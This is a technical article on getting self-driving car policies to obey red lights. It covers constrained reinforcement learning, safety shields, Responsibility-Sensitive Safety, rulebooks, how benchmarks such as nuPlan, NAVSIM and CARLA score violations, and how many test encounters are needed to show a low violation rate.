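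For red lights, reward should have priority over recorded human driving. The rule is short and a simulator can check it exactly, whereas recordings include violations and mislabelled lights. The red-light reward in *DriveZero* roughly halved violations without any imitation. Human data is more useful for teaching the car how to brake and how to treat the driver behind. No experiment described here compares starting from reward with starting from imitation on red-light violations, using the same network and simulator, so this judgement rests mainly on the form of the rule.

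### What companies publish and what they say

Waymo says it uses rewards and penalties in simulation, but its account does not compare this approach with imitation alone. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a published experiment by Waymo researchers, does not establish how the company trains the software in its current robotaxis.

Outsiders can check Nvidia's evidence more easily because the company has released the weights of Alpamayo 1.5. Yang and colleagues report that the model was trained on Nvidia's internal fleet recordings and public datasets. The independent tests above used the released model, so they do not measure the performance of any production car that uses Nvidia's technology.

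*SPACeR*, which came partly from the simulation company Applied Intuition, produces policies meant to simulate the surrounding traffic when engineers test a planner. A company can therefore use reinforcement learning heavily to develop a self-driving car without using it to train the policy that drives the car.

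## Enforcing traffic rules outside the reward

A finite penalty discourages a policy from running red lights but doesn't prevent it, no matter how training combines reward with human data. As violations become rare, training also has fewer of them to learn from. If a car runs one red light in 10,000 and loses 10 points each time, eliminating these last violations raises the average return by only 0.001 per light. Random differences between drives can easily hide a gain that small. A neural network may also respond badly to a combination of speed, signal and traffic that never came up in training, however large the penalty.

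### A limit on average violations

Constrained reinforcement learning counts violations separately from the reward. At each step, the code computes a reward r and a cost c, which might be 1 for crossing on red and 0 otherwise. Training then has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ C

where E is the average over many drives and C is a limit chosen by the designer.

A common way to enforce the limit is with a multiplier, λ. The policy trains on r − λc, and after each batch of drives the program adjusts λ:

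λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − C))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. Suppose C is 0.001, η is 10 and the car crosses on red in 2% of drives. Ignoring discounting, λ rises by 0.19 at each update while the violation rate stays at 2%. If a batch contains no violations, λ falls by 0.01. The program searches for the penalty size that designers would otherwise calculate or guess. However, the policy is still training against a finite penalty at any moment.

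A limit on the average also permits individual violations. A policy that runs one red light in every thousand drives meets a limit of 0.001, even if the violations all happen at one odd junction where it always runs the light. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crossing 30 seconds into the drive counts as 0.05, so a discounted limit of 0.01 would allow such a crossing in one drive out of five. If the designer sets C to zero, λ can never fall, and the policy may learn never to approach the line.

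Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations, mainly because the cost signal becomes sparse as the policy improves. For example, a policy that violates the rule in one drive in 1,000 will have no violations in about 61% of 500-drive batches, and each of those batches lowers λ.

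Hu and colleagues compared several methods in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The policy received exact values for the distance to the nearest traffic light and the light's current phase. The table shows results on a long route with a signalled junction, unsignalled junctions, a roundabout and a motorway. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and SAC-Lag adds the multiplier described above.

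| Method | Red-light violations | Collisions | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following formula, no learning | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| SAC | 4% | 24% | 72% |
| SAC-Lag | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 0% | 5% | 95% |

The comparison between SAC and SAC-Lag comes closest to isolating the effect of the constraint. SAC-Lag had half as many violations, but the standard deviations were 12 and 8 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. On a simpler road with two signalled junctions 470 m apart, both had a violation rate of 0% in heavy traffic. This is surprising for plain SAC, because its reward subtracted only 1 for running a light, while a single step at 14 m/s earned 2.8. The rates in each row of the table add up to 100%, which suggests that a drive ended at its first violation. If so, a car that ran a light also lost the 100 points for reaching its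 destination, which probably reduced violations more than the penalty did.

Hu and colleagues' own method limits predicted risk instead of counted violations. Several networks predict what will happen after each action, and the risk estimate combines the predicted cost with the uncertainty of the predictions. The method also changes how far ahead the networks predict and how much room the car keeps, so the constraint alone may not explain its better results. During testing, if an action's estimated risk is too high, the program adds random noise to the action, which doesn't ensure that the new one is safe.

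### Checking each action before the car takes it

A shield is a separate program that prevents unsafe actions from reaching the controls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while the other checks the policy's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both can run during training and on the road, and should interfere only when necessary.

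The shield needs a rule precise enough for a program to check. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on", X "at the next step", F "now or at some later step" and U "until". A red-light rule can be written as

G(red → not crossing)

This means the car does not cross the line while its light is red. For a stop sign, "(not crossing) U stopped" means the car does not cross until it has stopped. A program can translate such rules into a small state machine that tracks whether the car has broken them so far.

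Alshiekh and colleagues' shields enforce only safety rules, whose violations can always be detected after a finite time. "G(green → F crossing)", which requires the car to cross eventually after a green light, is not a safety rule, because a car that hasn't crossed yet might still do so later. A parked car satisfies the red-light rule, so the reward still has to make the car move. The red-light rule also depends on how the code defines "crossing". If it means touching a line that covers only one lane, the detour through the oncoming lane in Tartu obeys the rule.

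#### A red-light shield at 14 m/s

A shield has to act before the car reaches the line. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. They build the shield by treating driving as a game against the environment. They find every state from which the environment could force a violation, and the shield blocks actions that might lead to those states.

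For a light that is already red, the shield compares the distance to the line with the stopping distance, v²/2b, where v is the car's speed and b is the braking it can rely on. Suppose v is 14 m/s and b is 6 m/s², so the car needs 16.3 m to stop. The shield checks ten times a second whether the proposed action would leave enough room:

- At 20 m from the line, the policy proposes to hold its speed. That would leave 18.6 m, so the shield allows it.
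- At 17 m, holding speed would leave only 15.6 m. The shield brakes at 6 m/s² instead, and the car stops 0.7 m before the line.

Gentle braking has to begin about 33 m from the line, so the shield intervenes only when it is too late to stop comfortably. A policy that trains with a shield may also learn to rely on it, since the car stops legally even when the policy never brakes. Designers can discourage this by subtracting a little reward for each intervention.

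The shield also needs a model of the light. If a green light in the model can turn red without warning, the car must always be able to stop before the line. Its speed could be at most 7.7 m/s at 5 m from the line and 3.5 m/s at 1 m, so it would have to slow down for every green light. If yellow in the model always lasts at least 3 seconds, a car at 14 m/s can either stop within 16.3 m or cover 42 m before the light turns red. Every car then has at least one legal option, provided that real yellow lights also last at least 3 seconds.

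The guarantee can also fail if the shield overestimates how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 24.5 m to stop. If the shield assumes 6 m/s² and starts braking 17 m before the line, the car will stop 7.5 m past it.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They note that most shields assume the probabilities of what happens after each action are known, but designers seldom know them. Their shield works with a range of probabilities and requires the policy to obey the rule with at least a chosen probability, even in the worst case within that range. They prove that the shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe one. For a car, the range could cover wet and dry roads. The proof does not cover conditions outside the range, and a required probability below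 100% still allows some violations.

Some checks use learned predictions instead of a fixed model. In Huang (2025), *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, the policy chooses among 12 points up to 20 m ahead. For each choice, a network predicts how the car and its neighbours would move over the next second. If the predicted paths collide, the program subtracts 100,000,000 from that choice's score, which reduces its probability to practically zero.

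This mask is weaker than a shield that plans ahead because it predicts just one second of motion. At 14 m/s, the car covers 14 m in that second but needs 16.3 m to stop even with hard braking, so the first warning may come too late. If all 12 choices lead to a predicted collision, the program lowers every score by the same amount, which in exact arithmetic leaves the probabilities unchanged. The car then needs a separate emergency action. The method has no input for traffic signals, so it addresses collisions at junctions but not running red lights.

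### A safe distance from the car ahead

A red-light shield does not stop a car from hitting the vehicle in front. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) covers this case with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS aims to keep the car from ever causing a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent others from driving into it.

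For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a during its response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max.

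Suppose both cars travel at 14 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The gap must be at least

7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 12.25 ≈ 23.1 m

If the gap becomes smaller, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car stays within the assumed braking limit and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed that this lengthwise part of RSS prevents collisions, using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

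The assumed limits determine how safe and usable the rule is. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car needs a gap of 25.6 m. Allowing for unlimited braking raises the gap to 35.4 m, because the formula then treats every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the limits.

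RSS also includes the principle that "right-of-way is given, not taken", so a car with priority must still avoid a crash if it can. A car without priority may pull out if the other car has enough room to stop. This rule is more precise than a reward that penalises only collisions, but it still allows the car pulling out to make the other one brake.

### A virtual car at the stop line

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) treated stopping at a red light as a car-following problem. They trained a policy in SUMO on a road with two signalled junctions and a pedestrian crossing. The policy could change the car's speed once a second, by up to 3 m/s.

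Braoui and colleagues first used a reward that penalised the car if it failed to brake or stop within a set distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. With large distances, the car stopped too early. With smaller ones, it learned to break the rules without being penalised. They then placed a stationary virtual vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red, or a pedestrian was crossing. The policy could treat this vehicle like any other car ahead.

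The virtual vehicle gives the policy feedback that changes smoothly as the car approaches the line, so the policy no longer has to find a fixed boundary where the penalty begins. The reward includes 2 × log(T/2) whenever T, the time to collision in seconds, is below 2. For a car at 14 m/s, this term is zero at 28 m from the virtual vehicle, −1.4 at 14 m and −2.8 at 7 m. Training also kept an explicit penalty of 10 for running a red light.

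Braoui and colleagues trained one policy for fast driving and another for comfort, and reported no collisions in 25 test drives with each. They did not report a rate of red-light violations or test the two reward designs side by side, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

A car already close to the line when the light turns yellow cannot stop in time, so the program should add the virtual vehicle on yellow only if the car still has room to stop. On the road, a shield could apply the RSS formula to the same virtual vehicle. With the values above, the formula would require a gap of 35.4 m, so the car would start braking early enough to stop fairly gently.

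### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a car has to break one rule to obey another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for handling these conflicts. The team used it on cars at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, and a rulebook ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

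For example, a car may have to choose between hitting an obstacle and crossing a double line into an empty lane. If its rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above staying in lane, the car crosses the line. If the rulebook ranks stopping on red above progress, the car won't run a red light to save time, however much it would save. A car that uses a weighted sum instead might run the light if doing so saved enough time.

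The score can reflect how serious a violation is. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring speeding by how long it lasts and how far the car exceeds the limit, and scoring a collision by the energy transferred to people. A red-light rule could similarly distinguish creeping half a metre over the line from driving through the junction. Designers can also give rules the same rank, which lets them combine the rules in a weighted sum, or leave rules unranked relative to each other.

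Strict ranking can give too much weight to tiny differences. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, the car must wait at a green light even if waiting reduces that probability by only one in a billion. Avoiding this requires a threshold set by hand, as with the ranked rewards described earlier.

The choice of ranking can also make a crash more severe. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car towards the oncoming lane because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked above other collisions, the planner kept the car in its lane, and it crashed at a higher speed.

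Censi and colleagues' production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### What each guarantee depends on

| Method | What it can guarantee | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning | Average violations below a limit in the simulator, if training reaches it | A road that differs from the simulator |
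| Red-light shield | No crossing on red in any situation its model covers | A misread light, weaker brakes or a shorter yellow |
| RSS | No collision caused by the car | An undetected vehicle, or one that brakes harder than assumed |
| Virtual vehicle | Nothing by itself, since the policy still has to stop | A missing or late virtual vehicle |
| Rulebook | The best-ranked outcome among those the planner considers | A wrong prediction, a missing rule or a bad ranking |

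All five methods depend on the perception software. If it misreads one red light in 10,000 as green throughout the car's approach, even a perfect shield using the same reading will let the car run those red lights.

Even with accurate perception and a correct vehicle model, a rule can require the wrong action if it leaves out a relevant case. The formula "G(red → not crossing)" has no exceptions, but driving sometimes requires them:

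- **A police officer directs traffic.** In most countries, an officer's signals override the lights. A car that obeys only the light will refuse to move when the officer waves it through on red. More dangerously, it may drive on green when the officer has told it to stop.
- **An ambulance is stuck behind the car.** Moving a few metres past the line and to one side may let it through. Local laws differ on whether a driver may do this on red.
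- **The light is stuck on red.** A car that never crosses on red will wait until someone repairs the signal or moves the car.

Ranked exceptions can handle the first two cases. Suppose the rules, from highest to lowest, are to avoid collisions, obey a police officer, make way for an emergency vehicle, stop on red, and keep traffic moving. If the officer waves the car on and the junction is clear, waiting breaks a higher-ranked rule than crossing does, so the car goes. If an ambulance is behind it, the car edges forward as far as it safely can. Where the law forbids this, designers would put the red-light rule above the one about emergency vehicles.

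A stuck light is harder, because under this ranking the car waits forever. Moving "keep traffic moving" above "stop on red" would make the car run ordinary red lights too. Instead, the red-light rule needs to apply only when the signal is working, and the car has to judge this from how long it has waited. Suppose one red light in 10,000 is stuck, one working light in 1,000 stays red for more than two minutes, and one in a million for more than four. After two minutes, the probability that the light is stuck is about 9%. After four, it is about 99%, and the car could treat the junction like a stop sign if local law allows it.

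Each exception also creates a new way to run a red light by mistake. Suppose an officer waves the car through one red light in 50,000, and the software wrongly detects such a gesture at one in 10,000. Even if it never misses a real officer, five out of six detections will be false. The collision rule still applies, but the car should look for further evidence before crossing, such as other drivers following the same gesture.

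When the car can't tell whether an exception applies, it can stop somewhere safe and ask a person for help. This covers many cases that nobody wrote a rule for, and a few minutes' delay usually does less harm than entering a junction by mistake. But the delay also affects other road users. On a single lane carrying 600 vehicles an hour, a car that blocks the lane for five minutes holds up about 50 vehicles, and the queue of roughly 350 m may block the previous junction. Robotaxis have already stalled on public roads, and a car that stops in front of an ambulance may delay urgent care.

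How long the car should wait before using an exception therefore depends partly on whose delay and risk matter most. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not settle such questions alone. They want national or international regulations, based on informed public debate, to set the most important safety and liability priorities, and manufacturers to set the rest.

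## Testing signal compliance before road use

Before a car drives on public roads, engineers need to know how often it runs red lights. The usual benchmarks measure this poorly. Some do not count red-light violations, and others include so few red lights that running them can have little effect on a policy's score.

### Recordings, short rollouts and full drives

The simplest test compares the policy's plan with a recording of a human driver. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark's open-loop score, which measures how far the planned positions and headings are from the driver's. The car follows the recorded path regardless of the plan, so a bad plan doesn't change what happens next.

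A short rollout simulates the car along one planned path. In NAVSIM, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026), a controller steers a simple model of the car along the path for four seconds. The program checks the resulting positions against the map and surrounding traffic. The policy receives no new observations during that time.

In a full closed-loop test, the policy keeps observing and replanning as the car moves. nuPlan's closed-loop simulations last 15 seconds, while CARLA's cover whole routes.

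Suppose a car waits 2 m behind the line at a light that stays red for 30 seconds, and a faulty policy lets it creep forward at 0.1 m/s. The car reaches the line after 20 seconds, while the light is still red, so a test that ends sooner will miss the violation.

| Test | Time simulated | Distance crept | Crosses the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a recording | None; a four-second plan | 0.4 m in the plan, then back to the recorded position | No |
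| NAVSIM rollout | 4 seconds | 0.4 m | No |
| nuPlan closed loop | 15 seconds | 1.5 m | No |
| CARLA route | The whole wait | 3 m | Yes, after 20 seconds |

Comparing a plan with recorded human driving can still expose a large error in a single decision, such as driving through a junction where the human stopped. It works less well when the right choice depends on what other road users do next. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, gives the example of a car that must decide while overtaking whether to continue or return to its lane.

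A four-second rollout can catch a car that runs a red light at a steady 14 m/s if the car starts within 56 m of the line. A comfortable stop from that speed, braking at 3 m/s², takes 4.7 seconds, so the rollout ends before the car stops. If the car starts braking 32 m from the line, it reaches the line just as the rollout ends, still moving at 2 m/s, and the test misses the last 0.7 m of its stop, which is past the line.

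Closed-loop tests can also reveal a car that fails to set off on green or recovers badly after stopping too far forward. But their results depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. Vehicles that replay recorded movements may hit a stopped car from behind, and even in nuPlan's reactive mode, pedestrians and cyclists follow their recordings.

nuPlan's closed-loop test also says little about perception. Its labelling software tracks objects using past and future frames, which a car on the road cannot do, and the dataset leaves out heavy rain and night driving.

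### What each benchmark does about a red light

| Benchmark | Effect of crossing on red |
|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 and 2.0 | Multiplies the route's score by 0.7 |
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | Adds 0.4 to a sum of penalties that divides the score |
| nuPlan | None |
| NAVSIM v1 | None |
| NAVSIM v2 | Reduces the scene's score to zero, unless the recorded human also crossed |

nuPlan's closed-loop score for a scene is a product of four checks multiplied by a weighted average. The checks cover at-fault collisions, staying on the road, direction of travel and making progress. The average gives a weight of 5 to time to collision, 5 to progress along the route, 4 to the speed limit and 2 to comfort. *Mosaic* (2026), a more recent paper that uses the benchmark, also lists no component for traffic lights.

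This can put a law-abiding car behind one that runs the light. Suppose one car crosses an empty junction on red and otherwise drives perfectly. It scores 100. Another stops correctly and earns only 40% of the marks for progress, so its score is

100 × (5 + 5 × 0.4 + 4 + 2) / 16 ≈ 81

If it covers too little distance to pass the separate progress check, its score is zero.

NAVSIM v1 also has no term for lights. Version 2 adds one as a multiplier:

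score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16

The multipliers cover traffic-light compliance (TLC), at-fault collisions (NC), staying on the road (DAC) and driving direction (DDC). The average covers progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC).

*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes an exception in which the policy gets full marks for any component that the human driver's path also fails. This avoids penalising a policy for a mislabelled light, but it also excuses a real violation if the human driver committed one too.

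Mislabelled lights are a serious concern in nuPlan because Karnchanachari and colleagues infer the lights' colours from traffic rather than from the lamps. They label a light green when vehicles move through the junction, and red when vehicles slow or stand in the approach lane. The method covers only lanes with observed traffic. A queue behind a broken-down lorry could look like a red light, and a driver who runs a red light could make it look green.

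NAVSIM uses recordings from the same collection, so version 2 may have some of these errors and gaps. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), version 2's compliance check covers only the red-light areas represented in the evaluation program. A policy can therefore cross on red without penalty if the program has no label for that light.

### Scoring 95% of a route with two red lights

CARLA does penalise red-light violations, but the size of the penalty depends on the version. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each red-light violation multiplies the route-completion percentage by 0.7. A car that completes 95% of its route and runs two red lights scores

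95 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 47

Version 2.0 kept the 0.7 factor. The current version, 2.1, has applied since March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives each infraction a coefficient, which is 0.4 for a red light, and divides the route completion by one plus their sum. The same drive now scores

95 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.4) ≈ 53

The same driving gets a different score under the new formula, and CARLA advises against comparing results from 2.0 and 2.1. The organisers changed the formula because entrants had found that they could score higher by stopping partway through a route. The table shows this effect for a car that runs one red light in every tenth of its route.

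| Route completed | Red lights run | Score with 0.7 per violation | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 3 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 5 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 2.8 | 20.0 |

Under the old formula, this car scores almost four times as much by stopping at 30% as by finishing, whereas finishing scores highest under the new one. Stopping early can still score higher under the new formula in some cases. A car with no infractions after 95% of its route scores 95 if it stops there, but 71 if it finishes and runs one red light in the last 5%.

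A single driving score also does not show what went wrong. In version 1.0, hitting a pedestrian halves the score, so a car that completes 95% of its route and hits one pedestrian scores 47.5, slightly more than the car that runs two red lights. CARLA publishes the number of infractions of each type per kilometre. These rates are more informative, but they still depend on how many red lights the route contains. A rate of 0.1 violations per kilometre means running 5% of red lights if there are two per kilometre, but half of them if there is one every five kilometres.

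CARLA's example result file shows one red-light violation and a penalty factor of 0.8, but the published formulas give 0.7 in version 1.0 and 0.71 in version 2.1. Anyone recalculating a score should therefore check the code as well as the formulas.

### Fewer violations and lower scores in DriveZero

The clearest example of a benchmark failing to detect an improvement at red lights comes from the Xiaomi team's *DriveZero*, which tested a red-light reward. The reward cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03% of counted scenes. The comparison policy also received the state of the lights but had no reward for obeying them.

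The table gives the fall in each of the six nuPlan scores.

| nuPlan test set | Mode | No light reward | Light reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Non-reactive | 94.29 | 93.08 | −1.21 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 93.19 | 91.35 | −1.84 |
| Test14-hard | Non-reactive | 84.85 | 81.71 | −3.14 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive | 85.65 | 82.96 | −2.69 |
| Test14-random | Non-reactive | 93.79 | 92.36 | −1.43 |
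| Test14-random | Reactive | 93.09 | 91.79 | −1.30 |

A team that chose between these policies by nuPlan score would keep the one that ran nearly twice as many red lights.

Lost progress could explain the lower scores. Progress makes up 5/16 of the weighted average, so if nothing else changed, a progress score about 10 points lower would produce a drop of 3.14 points. The same drop could occur if the car failed the progress check in about 10 of the 272 scenes in Test14-hard, reducing each from an average score to zero. But *DriveZero* does not break these scores into components, so the light reward may also have made the policy worse at something else, such as avoiding collisions.

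The paper also omits the number of scenes used to calculate the violation rates. If there were about 1,100, there would be roughly 43 and 22 violations, a difference that chance variation between scenes would rarely produce. Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out because the paper reports only one policy of each kind.

The team ran this experiment in a smaller setup with 32 graphics processors and warns against comparing the scores with those of its main teacher policy, whose reward had no red-light term. None of the eight component scores in the breakdown of the teacher's nuPlan results covers traffic lights.

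### Reading a leaderboard claim

A top nuPlan score therefore reflects collisions, progress, speed and comfort. Jaeger and colleagues reported the first purely learned policy to beat PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, in both traffic modes of Val14. The policy won by about one point in each mode, after they matched its reward to nuPlan's weights and doubled the training data. In Xiaomi's experiment, adding a red-light reward lowered the scores on the same two tests by 1.2 and 1.8 points. The drop may differ for another policy, but it could be enough to reverse a one-point lead.

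Another weakness of Val14 is that a planner can do very well on it by following its lane and checking for collisions, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points out. Small differences near the top of the table are therefore weak evidence of better driving, even on the aspects that nuPlan measures.

NAVSIM v2 scores compliance with traffic lights, but the 12 systems' scores mentioned earlier are all at least 97.6, which is too similar to rank them. Their total scores range from 25.1 to 57.1. In the first of the test's two stages, the system with the lowest total scored 99.6 for light compliance, and the system with the highest total scored 99.3.

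One likely reason is that few scenes give a policy the chance to run a red light within four seconds. If only 5 scenes in 100 did, a policy that ignored every light would still score 95 for compliance, and a score of 98.4 would mean running about a third of the red lights. If every scene did, the same score would mean running 1.6% of them. To interpret the score, readers need to know how many scenes gave the policy that chance.

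Two NAVSIM v2 totals may also have been calculated under different rules. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores calculated before the benchmark's maintainers corrected the exception for human violations. Some papers report only one stage of the test, while others report both. The two-stage score is the score from the original scene multiplied by a weighted average of scores from artificial continuations. Continuations that start closest to where the policy's first path ended get the most weight. Any total therefore needs to be reported with the version and the set of scenes used.

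### A red-light test

A useful test starts with the number of red lights the car met and how many of them it ran. The engineers can build it as follows:

1. **Define a violation.** For example, the front of the car crosses the stop line, extended across the whole road, while the light for its movement is red. A car that crossed on yellow and is still clearing the junction does not count. The definition should match the one in the reward, unlike in Tartu, where a mismatch accounted for most of the recorded violations.
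2. **Define and count encounters.** An encounter could begin when the car comes within 60 m of a stop line, and count if the light is yellow or red at any time before the car crosses. Green approaches need a separate count.
3. **Vary the conditions.** The table gives one possible set.
4. **Run each case twice.** In one run, the policy receives the true state of the light. In the other, it relies on the perception software. A violation that occurs only in the second run points to perception, while one that occurs in both points to the policy or its controls.
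5. **Report violations separately.** The report should give violations and encounters for each condition, along with needless stops on green, hard braking and the benchmark total.

| Condition | Values | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the line when yellow appears | 10 to 80 m, in steps of 10 m | Stopping or going when the other choice was safer |
| Length of yellow | 3, 3.5, 4 and 5 seconds | Relying on one memorised duration |
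| Length of red | 5, 30 and 120 seconds | Creeping, or setting off after a fixed wait |
| View of the signal | Clear, behind a lorry, against low sun | Treating a missing reading as green |
| Other traffic | None, a close follower, cross traffic, a neighbouring lane moving on an arrow | Reacting to other vehicles instead of the light |

These values give 8 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,152 combinations. Running each about 260 times, with small random changes in speed and position, produces roughly 300,000 encounters.

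Research papers commonly report component scores. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, reports its total NAVSIM v2 score and the main component scores for each stage. The traffic-light score would be much easier to interpret if papers also reported how many times the car encountered a traffic light.

### Why 300,000 clean encounters

A clean test does not prove that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in n encounters is

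(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, or about −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the car needs about 300,000 encounters without a violation. If violations occur, the test has to be longer:

| Violations observed | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
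|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 630,000 |

Existing benchmarks are much too small to show that a policy almost never runs a red light. NAVSIM's standard test set has 12,146 scenes, according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026). Even if every scene contained a red light and a policy obeyed them all, the result would only show a violation rate below about 1 in 4,000.

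At 30 seconds per encounter, 300,000 encounters amount to 104 days of continuous driving. A simulator running 50 times faster than real time would finish them in about two days, though rendering realistic camera images could make it take much longer.

It is harder to make test encounters independent than to run a large number of them. Suppose a policy always runs the light at one junction in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual signal layout. Engineers who test it 3,000 times at each of 100 junctions get 300,000 encounters but have about a 90% chance of missing every such junction. For faults of this kind, the sample size is 100, and a test with no violations shows only that the policy fails at fewer than about 3% of junctions.

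A clean test result is also weaker evidence when a team tests many versions of a policy and picks one that passes. Suppose the team tests 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 1 in 100,000. Each version has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Because the chosen version's clean record is partly luck, the team should test it again on encounters not used to train or select it.

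### Concentrating on rare cases

Most encounters in a random sample involve easy lights. If a lorry hides the signal in 1 encounter out of 1,000, a random sample of 300,000 contains about 300 such cases. If the car runs none of those 300 lights, this only shows that it runs fewer than 1% of lights hidden by lorries. Engineers can instead simulate 30,000 encounters in which a lorry hides the signal. If the car runs none of those lights, its failure rate in that condition is below 1 in 10,000.

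To estimate the overall rate, they multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often it occurs on the road, then add the results:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is each condition's share of encounters and p is its failure rate. The table uses invented figures to show how much a rare condition can contribute.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Violations per million encounters |
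|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| Low sun | 0.9% | 1 in 2,000 | 4.5 |
| Signal hidden by a lorry | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10.0 |

The total is 15.5 violations per million encounters, and almost two-thirds come from the rarest condition. If lorries hide the signal in 0.5% of encounters, the total rises to about 55. Each condition's share of encounters therefore has to come from observations on real roads, since the engineers choose how often it occurs in the simulator.

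A program can also search for failures by varying the speed, timing and traffic until the car runs a red light. This finds faults quickly, but the share of failed cases cannot be used as a violation rate because the program picks conditions for their difficulty. A search that finds no failures also does not rule out failures in conditions the program cannot create.

The choice of test scenes can reverse the ranking of two planners. The self-play policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* scored almost twice as high as the rule-based PDM planner on the difficult scenes, but on 1,000 randomly selected scenes it scored 58.8 and PDM scored 63.7. Both comparisons used the same car-following model for traffic.

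Test results also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. On the difficult scenes, the self-play policy led an imitation model by 26 points when copies of itself drove the other vehicles, but by only 1 point when those vehicles replayed their recorded movements. interPlan, which extends nuPlan with hand-made unusual scenes, still relies on a single car-following model for the other cars. A policy that handles those cars safely may not handle a driver who follows too closely or enters the junction late.

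Simulated images of traffic lights also have to cause the perception software to make errors as often as it does on real images. Suppose the software misreads 1 in 1,000 real red lights for the car's whole approach, but only 1 in 100,000 simulated ones, because the simulated lamps have no glare or flicker. A larger simulated test would measure the simulated rate more precisely, but that rate would still be 100 times too low. Engineers can check for this mismatch by reconstructing recorded approaches in the simulator and comparing the software's errors on the real and simulated images.

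## Judging the record on public roads

Engineers can test the policy, the cameras and the rules separately in simulation, but on a public road all three act together. When a car runs a red light, the fault may lie in the perception software, the map, the policy, a hand-written rule, the brakes or a person. Outsiders seldom learn which, and they almost never learn whether a flawed reward, copied human behaviour or missing training data caused the error.

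How to interpret a car's record on public roads also depends on who is responsible for the driving. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as driver assistance. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and intervene when necessary. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

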